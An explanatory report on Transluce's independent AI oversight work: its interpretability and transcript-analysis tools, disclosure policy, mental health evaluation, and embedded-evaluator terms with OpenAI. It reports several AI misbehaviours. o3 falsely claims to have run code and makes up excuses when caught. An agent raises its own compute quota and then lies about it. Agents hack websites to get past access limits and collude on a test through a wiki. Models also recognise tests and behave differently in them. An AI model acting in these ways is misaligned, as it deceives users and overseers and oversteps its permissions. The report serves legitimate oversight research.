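# Sarah Schwettmann and Transluce on independent, public-interest oversight of frontier AI

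## Why do Schwettmann and Transluce want tools for understanding AI to be public and independent?

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds software for examining AI systems and publishes what it finds. Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt launched the lab in October 2024. Steinhardt, the chief executive, also runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, came from MIT, where she earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences and then worked as a research scientist, according to her profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

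MAIA, an MIT project she led jointly with Tamar Rott Shaham, resembled Transluce's later work. It uses one AI model to run experiments on another. For example, a user asks what a particular neuron responds to. A neuron is a single unit in a network that outputs a number for each input. As the Bau Lab explains in *Automated Interpretability*, a language model then proposes inputs, looks at the neuron's responses and uses them to plan further experiments.

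Evaluating a model means putting it in chosen situations and measuring what it does. Tests of a capability, such as fixing bugs in code, usually have a right answer to score against, but tests for behaviours such as flattery or encouraging a user's delusions do not. In *Toward a Public Science of Model Behavior*, a July 2026 essay, Transluce's researchers describe an evaluation of behaviour as a set of representative situations in which the model could plausibly show the behaviour, together with a way to determine how often it does.

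A developer can run such tests using the model's trained parameters, its training data, logs of real conversations and unreleased versions of the model. An outsider can usually only send the model text and read its replies. OpenAI, for instance, builds some evaluations by re-running its models on de-identified user conversations, and nobody outside OpenAI can do that without its help. Developers publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. According to the essay, the methods behind these cards vary a great deal, and the cards rarely contain enough detail for anyone to hold a company to account.

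### The founders' argument

In the letter that introduced Transluce, Schwettmann and Steinhardt write that even experts cannot reliably predict how a complex AI system will behave once it is in use, and that people are adopting these systems faster than any technology in recent memory. Somebody therefore has to examine each model and judge whether it is safe to release. Because the consequences affect everyone, the founders think this judgement should be discussed publicly.

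Transluce's founders write that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because safety judgements conflict with commercial priorities. The word "primary" leaves room for companies to test their own models, but not for those tests to settle whether the models are safe. Transluce's later fundraising appeal, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, also says that society cannot rely on developers to "grade their own homework".

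From this the founders conclude that the tools and procedures for auditing AI should be openly validated, responsive to public feedback and accessible to third-party evaluators, meaning organisations outside the developer that test its models. But a conflict of interest only justifies having an outsider examine the models, and a confidential auditor with secret methods could do that. The case for openness also depends on a premise the letter mentions only in passing, that the methods are immature and outside experts need to vet them before anyone can trust the results. Accountants can work in private because the rules of accounting are largely settled, whereas there is no settled way to establish that a language model is honest.

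The 2026 essay describes public checking in more detail. It calls for evaluators to publish the underlying records of model behaviour as well as the scores, so that readers can spot behaviours the evaluator missed. It also calls for outsiders to be able to challenge a misleading evaluation, rerun it with changes and post the corrected version alongside the original.

The founders' other main premise is that studying AI by hand does not scale. Human researchers do most of the work this way, but a single model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. The founders propose training AI models to do much of this work by searching through the material, explaining it to people and taking correction from them.

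They also planned for Transluce to start by applying its tools in public to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect, so that others could check the analyses. Once the methods had held up to that checking, Transluce would work with frontier labs (the companies building the most capable models) and governments to bring internal assessments up to the public standard. The two stages overlapped within six months, when Transluce was publishing on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3.

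### What oversight should measure

In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published in November 2025, Schwettmann (2025) asked what it would take to oversee a whole system in use, a question the letter had left vague. Researchers have usually treated oversight as part of training, where they check whether a model matches human judgements and gets tasks right. Schwettmann argued that even a model that matched human preferences perfectly would need continuous measurement after training, because the conditions around it keep changing.

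Schwettmann drew on Richard Cook, who wrote that running complex systems without failures requires close contact with failure. Operators need to know how near they are to the point where performance starts to break down, and which changes push them nearer. For an AI system, she divided this work into steps. The evaluator first defines the behaviour precisely, then finds situations that bring it out and varies them one feature at a time to see what the behaviour depends on. The last step is to estimate how often such situations occur in real life, using user data if the evaluator has any and simulated users otherwise. Outsiders are weakest at this step because the companies hold the user data.

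Schwettmann thinks overseers can keep up because they can specialise. Transluce is betting that training a model heavily on the enormous quantities of data AI systems produce about themselves, such as transcripts and neuron activations, can make it very good at oversight without making it very good at everything. If that is right, a small nonprofit can examine a frontier model without building one. If oversight skill depends on general capability, the AI companies will always have the best overseers, and independent examination will be much harder to do. Transluce's early results provide some evidence on this question, but only for narrow tasks.

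### How the tools work

The clearest of those results is in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which has Schwettmann among its lead authors. The team wanted a plain-English description of every neuron of the main type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For each neuron, they collected the passages that activated it most strongly. A language model, the explainer, used these passages to propose up to 25 descriptions. A second model, the simulator, then received only a description and some new text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word.

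The score of a description *h* is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the neuron's activations on the fresh text. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the description has no predictive value. For one neuron, the explainer's candidates included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The researchers kept the best candidate for each neuron and trained cheaper explainers on those descriptions.

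They described all 458,752 neurons for about $0.046 each. On a sample of 100 neurons, the machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for those of a human expert, one of the authors. The expert spent six hours on the sample. At that pace, writing one description per neuron would take a person about 27,500 hours. The machine's advantage in quality is less certain than its advantage in cost, because it had 25 attempts per neuron where the human averaged three, and the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. With a simulator that had not been, the machine scored 0.38 and the human 0.34. Choi and colleagues also warn that the descriptions cover mainly what activates a neuron most strongly, and do not explain how the model reaches its decisions.

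Monitor, an interface that Transluce released alongside this work, uses these descriptions. A user gives the model a prompt, sees which neurons were active, with related ones grouped together, and can then turn a group up or down to see how the answer changes. In one anecdote that gives a fair idea of what the tool is for, an early user asked Llama how many times the letter "r" occurs in "berry", and it answered zero. The active neurons included a cluster related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, Llama answered two.

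An investigator agent is an AI model that converses with another model to bring out a specified behaviour, without needing access to that model's internals. It starts from a written definition of the behaviour and learns by trial and error. It writes an opening message, the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply against the definition. High scores reinforce whatever the investigator did. This works poorly for rare behaviours, because an investigator that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore samples replies from a separate "proposal" model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the target's tendency towards the behaviour. This gives the investigator a smoother signal than waiting for the target to produce the behaviour by chance.

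*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Docent, a system for analysing AI agents using existing transcripts. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. One transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), more than anyone will read carefully. A user types a loose description of a behaviour, such as "sycophancy", and Docent turns it into a detailed rubric for deciding whether a transcript contains that behaviour. Human experts can correct the rubric.

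Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* gives an example of why an outsider would want the transcripts as well as the score. OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved 68.6% of the tasks in InterCode, the kind of benchmark evaluators use to gauge the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Docent showed that the agent had tried to use software packages that were missing from the test environment. With the packages installed, the same model solved 78%, so anyone who had relied on the first score would have underestimated it.

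### How open the tools are

Transluce kept its first promises quickly. Eight days after the launch it created *observatory*, a public repository for the neuron description and Monitor code. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. The explainer and simulator models can be downloaded from Transluce's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By mid-2026 Transluce's GitHub page also showed MIT licences on WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviours, and on code for training models to explain their own computations.

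Docent is less open. Anyone can read its code, but the repository carried no licence label on that page, and public code does not by itself come with a right to reuse it. The Python package for connecting to Docent is under Apache-2.0, another permissive licence, according to DepScope's *docent-python*. Running the whole platform on one's own machines is "not a generally supported path today", according to Transluce's *Self-hosting*, so most users depend on Transluce's servers, and organisations with sensitive data have to arrange a deployment with Transluce. These limits matter because Docent is the tool with the widest reach. Transluce counts more than 25 organisations among its users, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government evaluators.

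Transluce's tools are also not wholly independent of the companies under examination, because they rely on those companies' models. The setup instructions for *observatory* list keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial services as always required, and Choi and colleagues produced their database of descriptions with an OpenAI model. In the same study, however, an explainer built on the small open-weight Llama scored higher than the one built on OpenAI's model, so this reliance could be reduced.

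### Objections, and the limits Transluce sets

When the founders' letter appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Goodhart's law is that once people aim at a measure, it stops tracking what it was supposed to measure. For example, a developer with a copy of the test can train its model to pass. The reader preferred evaluation as a service, in which the evaluator keeps the test and can count each lab's attempts.

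This is a serious problem for the founders' position. Investigator agents reduce it somewhat, because they generate new situations instead of repeating a fixed test. But a developer can download an open investigator and train a model against it without limit. That may be harmless, or even useful, if the model really loses the bad behaviour, but it is dangerous if the model learns only to recognise the investigator's style. Keeping the test secret also has a drawback, since the public must then take the evaluator's word for what it contains. The workable compromise is to publish the method and hold back some of the test items, and Transluce has since moved towards this. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, reserves the right to withhold a subset of attack prompts so that Transluce can later check whether a developer has fixed the general problem.

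Another reader asked how the tools could work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights are closed. Investigator agents and Docent can work on closed models because the agents only need to send text and read replies, and Docent only needs transcripts. Neuron descriptions and Monitor need the model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model unless the company grants privileged access. The founders say their tools extend to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is true for studying the models' behaviour but much less so for studying their internals.

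Transluce's disclosure policy also limits how openly it shares findings. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if the flaw is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, malicious actors could soon exploit it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. A universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards on all kinds of requests, would generally count. Following the custom in computer security, Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw first and, if the system is already on the market, goes public within 60 days. Both sides can agree to extend that period while the developer works on a fix in good faith.

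Transluce mostly studies behavioural flaws, such as sycophancy, deception or poor handling of a mental health crisis. It does not promise developers advance notice of these flaws, and decides case by case. Transluce rightly reasons that there is often no quick fix, so a waiting period protects nobody, while publicity may help consumers choose a safer product and gives attackers little help.

Two of the exceptions matter more than the 60-day rule. The first lets Transluce withhold details that would mainly help people do harm, such as instructions for weapons, and few would object to it. The second covers work under privileged access, where a non-disclosure agreement may prevent Transluce from following the policy at all. Transluce promises to keep to the policy's spirit in those cases as far as the contract permits. A company that grants deeper access may therefore have more control over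 what the public learns, which the founders objected to in their letter.

Transluce's description of itself has shifted in emphasis over the same period, from building tools to evaluating AI systems. In their letter, the founders introduced a lab that builds "open, scalable technology for understanding AI systems" and said they would use their tools to drive an industry standard for trustworthy AI. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, as updated in November 2026, the lab is "dedicated to advancing independent, transparent, and trustworthy evaluations of AI systems". Its work has shifted too. Three of the nine items from 2025 on Transluce's *Research* page are evaluations, while eleven of the sixteen from 2026 are evaluations or investigations of incidents involving AI agents. Transluce now also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that it founded to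 set standards. The founders promised in their letter to release the technology as open source; in the policy, Transluce says it will make its tools "widely available", which is a fair description of Docent.

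## What has Transluce found, and how much did the companies' cooperation matter?

AI companies have helped Transluce much more on some projects than on others. In April 2025 OpenAI let it test a model called o3 before release. For a mental health evaluation in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it privileged access, which ordinary customers and researchers do not get. A few weeks later, Transluce's researchers used only publicly available records to investigate AI agents on the public internet.

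### Testing o3 before release

o3 was one of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning text, before they answer. Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, with both founders among the authors, on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. Human testers and investigator agents held more than 1,000 conversations with an early version, and the researchers used Docent to sort the transcripts and pick out surprising behaviour.

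Transluce found that o3 often claimed to have done things it had not done, such as running code. OpenAI built o3 to use tools, including web browsing and the programming language Python, according to its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. But the version Transluce tested had no tools, so every claim to have run a program was false. In 71 transcripts, o3 described running code on its own laptop. In one case, it said it had copied the numbers in its answer from a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT".

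In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and, when the user questioned it, said there was overwhelming statistical evidence that it was prime. When pressed further, o3 said it had checked the number with a Python mathematics library, and it gave the program's supposed output, including performance figures. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 still did not admit that it had never run a program. It said it had mistyped the number, then that it had generated a real prime but lost it to a clipboard glitch. It said it couldn't recover the original because it had already closed the Python session.

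Transluce needed no inside information to catch this. Anyone can check whether a number is divisible by 3, and the testers knew the model had no way to run code. But the 71 transcripts can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would see the behaviour. The testers and agents were looking for problems, and o3 in ChatGPT had a Python tool, which gives a model less reason to pretend it ran code.

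Transluce also tested two older reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, and found that they made similar false claims. The reasoning models as a group did so more often than OpenAI's GPT models. These results make it unlikely that the behaviour was a glitch in one unfinished version, and suggest that something in how OpenAI builds reasoning models encourages it.

Transluce proposed several causes. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, so a model that is unsure gains more by guessing confidently than by saying it cannot do the task. Pretending to use a code tool may even help a model reach the right answer on some training problems, and the habit could then persist with users who take it literally. Transluce also suggested that the problem arises because OpenAI's system discards the chain of thought after each reply. When a user asks how the model arrived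 at an earlier answer, it no longer has that reasoning and can only admit this or make up a plausible explanation.

An evaluator who sees only the replies can't tell which of these explanations is right. Finding out would take access to the chains of thought, or the ability to retrain the model with different rewards, and OpenAI controlled both.

OpenAI's system card does not report the finding in its sections on hallucinations or outside assessments, where a reader would look for it. The hallucinations section covers factual questions. On questions about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, against 16% for o1, but it also answered more of them correctly (59% against 47%). OpenAI attributes both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The section on outside assessments describes work by METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and mentions testing by the US and UK governments' AI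 institutes, but it does not mention Transluce.

Apollo's result came closest to Transluce's. In one Apollo test, an agent told not to change its computing quota raised it from 100 credits to 500, then told an administrator it had kept to the original limit. But Apollo had strongly nudged the model to pursue a goal, whereas Transluce's user had only asked for a prime number.

OpenAI has since worked on the broader problem. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken a shortcut. In September 2026, its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* advertised gains in factuality and alignment. The same month, OpenAI disclosed more cases of models fabricating information, as Moon reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026), so the problem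 continued after o3. None of this shows that Transluce's report prompted OpenAI's later work, since hallucination was already a well-known fault of language models.

Early access mainly saved Transluce time. It let Transluce publish on the day o3 went on sale, though any customer could have held the same conversations from then on. But Transluce had tested an unfinished version, so its counts may not hold for the released model. OpenAI's help to early testers also varied. METR worked for 15 days, and OpenAI shared some internal results to help METR interpret its own.

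### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

The mental health evaluation was far larger, and the companies contributed more to it. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between AI models and 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Many of these users were designed as difficult edge cases. Transluce tested 77 model variants from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026.

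Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, including endorsing suicide, reinforcing delusions and helping the user connect with human support. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define the behaviours and validate the definitions. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest, which Transluce identified during the work, are less clear-cut.

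Simulation lets researchers study dangerous replies without exposing anyone to them. It also makes comparisons between models fairer, because researchers can test every model with the same user profile, whereas real users' conversations vary.

Transluce's simulated users may not talk like real ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic helped it address this problem. According to Axios' *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), the two companies scanned user chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users more realistic and to check its simulators and judges. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that artificial test prompts can be unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and that companies usually cannot share real conversations because they are private.

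Sending patterns instead of conversations protects users' privacy, but it makes the evaluator rely on the company's interpretation of its data. Transluce published a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, so readers can see what it worked from, but neither they nor Transluce can check the description against the original conversations. The usage data also came from only two companies, so the simulated users may resemble people who talk to Gemini or DeepSeek less closely.

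OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce privileged access so it could compare their programming interfaces (APIs) with their consumer apps. An API lets software send text to a model and receive the reply. Most evaluators test models this way because it is easy to automate. Most of the public uses an app, where the company may add instructions and safeguards around the same model. An evaluator who tests only the API will therefore raise false alarms if the app is much safer, or miss real dangers if it is less safe.

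Transluce found that, apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API. This suggests that API tests of these behaviours are not badly misleading, which is reassuring for independent evaluators but less so for users, who might have assumed that the apps had much stronger protection. Outsiders can attempt a version of this comparison, because anyone can use the apps. For example, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared API replies with those in chat interfaces such as ChatGPT's when the conversation turned delusional or conspiratorial.

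The newest models did much better than their predecessors. They reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users towards human support more often. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because companies no longer offered them in their apps by the time of the study. People who used those models in the apps in 2024 or 2025 may have had different safeguards.

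The remaining failures tended to occur when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes. Schwettmann told Axios that while she worked on the study, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

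Models now often mix help and harm in one reply, for example by giving advice to seek support and then the text the user asked for. Older models were more likely to provide the harmful material without any expression of concern. A test that only checked replies for a crisis line would therefore have missed much of the remaining problem. Schwettmann expects that some failures will always occur and wants evaluators to anticipate them.

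Tests with simulated users can't measure how often any of this happens in real life. The 36% rate came from profiles built to be difficult, so it doesn't mean that 36% of distressed people get such replies. The tests also can't establish whether a reply would make a real person worse. And 20 messages is short compared with a conversation that someone returns to for weeks. Other research that Axios mentions finds chatbots weakest at noticing subtle cues over longer periods. To fill these gaps, researchers would need to follow real users with their consent, or the companies would need to examine their own records and let someone check the results.

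Transluce released the transcripts, user profiles, scoring rubrics and more than a million judging results. A reader who thinks the judges were too lenient on a company that cooperated can read the conversations and rescore them. Schwettmann said Transluce also planned to open-source the evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

### AI agents on the public internet

The third body of work began with incidents that AI companies had not announced. After the news in summer 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, volunteers started searching the web for traces of other agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the first big discovery, that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. According to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, OpenAI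 had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

Transluce and several outside collaborators then looked through the records of urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses for security problems. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The activity went back to at least 6 March 2026, about two months before the earliest incident then known, and there was weaker evidence of it from November 2025. Steinhardt is a co-author of the paper, but Schwettmann is not.

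On three occasions in May and June, agents tried to break into the websites of public data providers: a University of New Mexico library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health institute. The researchers saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded. The attempts are worrying because nobody seems to have asked the agents to hack anything. They appeared to be looking up statistics, and they turned to hacking when ordinary methods failed.

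A week later the group published a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which also drew on a Portuguese web archive. Agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site in one day in June, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. Agents made a similar attempt on Library and Archives Canada while searching for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The researchers found no case in these records of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public. The Department of Education said it had observed no impact on its services.

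Public records are incomplete, so they can't prove that nothing worse happened. The security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating the same affair, also using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents did get into some staging environments, the private copies of websites that developers use for testing. It also reports that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so public information cannot rule out access to sensitive data. Transluce had given a similar warning about its own findings. The two investigations show how much such work depends on which traces survive and who happens to look at them.

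It was also hard to establish whose agents they were. A public record typically shows which address an agent requested and when, but not which model sent the request, who was running it or what instructions it had. In their first report, Cable and colleagues linked two of the three hacking attempts to the agents from the German wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched. That link is fairly strong, but it points to OpenAI only because the company had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. On the day the report came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

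The evidence in the second report was more circumstantial. The requests to the Department of Education matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google test of how well AI systems find obscure facts. The agents were probably working on that question, but many developers could run the same test. More than 10,000 requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", which hints at OpenAI, but anyone could have added it. In the Canadian case, the only evidence was a general similarity to earlier activity, and the researchers declined to attribute the case to OpenAI with confidence.

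Volunteers have continued the search, and Transluce publishes some of their findings on its *Incident Investigations* page. Transluce labels two of the three volunteer posts from October 2026 "model and operator unknown". The third names several MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that had tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, but the volunteers did not establish that any attempt had worked.

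Public traces reveal even less about why the agents acted as they did. Cable and colleagues noticed that the agents' methods became more aggressive between November and June, and suggested that the agents may have learned this over successive rounds of training. They say the evidence is consistent with this idea but does not prove it. OpenAI could test it by checking its training records. METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in suggests what such access adds. By examining the agents' reasoning, METR could say that their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored.

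### When outsiders need the companies

Outsiders need little help from companies to show that a model can misbehave, if the misbehaviour is visible in what the model writes or does. Even in the mental health study, which involved three companies, the main result came from API tests that any well-funded evaluator could have run. The companies' data made the simulated users more believable, and access to the apps confirmed that the API results were a fair guide to the products. Both improved the study, but the sharp fall in reinforced delusions would probably have shown up without them.

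Evaluators need companies' cooperation much more when they ask how often something happens among real users, what in a model's training caused it, or whose agent was responsible. The answers are in conversation logs, training records and chains of thought, which companies keep private. The most important open question in each of Transluce's three projects was of this kind.

But companies choose what they cooperate on. OpenAI gave testers access to o3 and shared mental health data, yet it reportedly kept quiet about the agents on the wiki. An evaluator working only by invitation would have had no reason to look for them. Transluce could ask about those agents because the traces were public, and OpenAI's acknowledgement then settled questions that the traces could not. Cooperation and outside investigation therefore depend on each other, and an agreement that gave an evaluator inside access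 but barred it from investigating the company from outside would leave the public worse off.

Some of a company's safety work, such as its internal tests for deception, leaves no public traces. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week attempt to examine such tests from inside the company.

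## On what terms can outside evaluators work inside AI companies?

Embedded evaluation means that outside evaluators work inside a developer's own systems and offices for a period. It was almost unknown before 2026. Until then, evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model through an API. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warned in January that evaluators often had limited access, information and time. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators in, and Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is one of the first results. The pilot's terms determine how much Transluce can see and how much of that the public will learn.

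### Why evaluators want more than a finished model

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of testing only the final version of a model before release. One is that developers use their models internally long before releasing them, and some of the worst dangers may arise during that period. For instance, a model could start running inside the company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

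Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. An evaluator needs to know whether the company's monitoring covers all of its agents and what staff do when a monitor flags something, and can't learn either by sending prompts to the model.

Apollo's remaining reason is that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, a problem that Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) covers in more detail. A model that acts honestly only because it has recognised the test will pass. This is a good argument for letting evaluators read a model's chain of thought or examine its internals, but a company could allow both remotely, so the case for having evaluators work on site depends mostly on the other two reasons.

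Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for having outside evaluators work on site at AI companies in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper for the AI policy research group GovAI. They accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely, but they expect people on site to learn more from staff and to follow up surprises more easily. They also think companies can protect sensitive systems better on their own premises. Regulators already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

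METR had tried it twice by then. Working inside the companies helped, but it did not guarantee access to the most important evidence. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

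Companies have reasons to be wary of hosting evaluators on site, who will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may uncover things that embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. Hosting them also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies vet evaluators, supervise them, limit what they take off site and require a cooling-off period. These precautions are sensible, but each also gives the company some control over its evaluators.

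The GovAI paper recommends that evaluators cover at least three areas:

- how the company monitors its internal agents
- what restrictions stop those agents from doing harm
- whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend

Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board and, if that failed, eventually to a government body.

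### What evaluators asked for and what companies promised

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce chairs, had published a more general standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations of any kind. Requirement 2.3 is that evaluators publish and follow a conflict of interest policy, and Transluce designed its own to comply. The Forum also counts METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, among the early adopters.

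Embedding evaluators in AI companies came under active discussion in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in became public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, a vaguer promise that they could keep without giving anyone employee-like access.

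On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which sought to make the promises specific. More than 100 people had signed when it came out, and Transluce now counts more than 200, including Schwettmann, Steinhardt, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not formally bind Transluce, but it is the clearest statement of what Transluce's leaders think an embedded evaluator needs.

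The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no significant commercial business with the company beyond the evaluation. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process that protects only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They should also be able to talk to the board promptly, without anyone filtering what they say.

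Two other conditions would be harder for a company to accept. The signatories want protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also want the same access as the company's "highly privileged employees", including the systems, data and tools available to senior staff who assess similar risks, and candid one-on-one conversations with the people who do the work.

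Four days later OpenAI set out its own approach. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI wants assessors to focus largely on safety claims, which are specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether OpenAI's teams followed the conditions they had set. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, and the right to request redactions.

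Checking claims gives an evaluator a clear task, but the company chooses which claims to make. An evaluator who checks only those claims could miss a danger the company had not thought of. Apollo Research also favours a design based on claims, but says in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

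### The terms of Transluce's pilot

Transluce announced its agreement with OpenAI on 13 November 2026. Starting in early December, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The tests are from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves. The review will run into mid-January 2027, so there are no findings yet and only the terms can be judged.

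The terms give Transluce access it did not have before. Its staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. They can also see selected internal evaluations, a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. They may run some of their own tools and tests on the models.

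In the o3 study, Transluce could see that the model had made things up but could not find out why. With chains of thought and training transcripts, it could check whether a model had planned a deception and whether OpenAI's tests detected it. A test is flawed if it passes a model whose private reasoning shows it misleading the user, and someone outside the company would have great trouble discovering that flaw.

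Even so, Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It gets a selection of models, evaluations and documents, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. This falls well short of what the letter calls for, and of GovAI's recommendation that evaluators get what they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. Transluce's published terms also do not mention interviews with staff. To partly make up for these limits, Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

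Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, which is stricter than the letter's requirement that payment not depend on the findings. OpenAI will cover computing costs and supply devices and a temporary workspace, which is hard to avoid when the work has to happen on OpenAI's machines.

OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team, and can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. The letter sets no condition on vetting, and GovAI lists it among the reasonable protections for trade secrets. But a company could use "confidentiality" to keep out its sharpest critics. Transluce could guard against that by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down, as it already plans to do for access requests.

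The biggest departures from the letter concern publication. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so that phrase covers much more than the letter's list of protected interests. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which would warn readers to be careful but not let them check the evidence.

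The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This is the worst of the terms, because studying unreleased models is a large part of the reason to embed evaluators. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests missed it, the public report could not include that result. Security or trade secrets might justify withholding particular details, but the letter's conditions don't allow a ban on all results.

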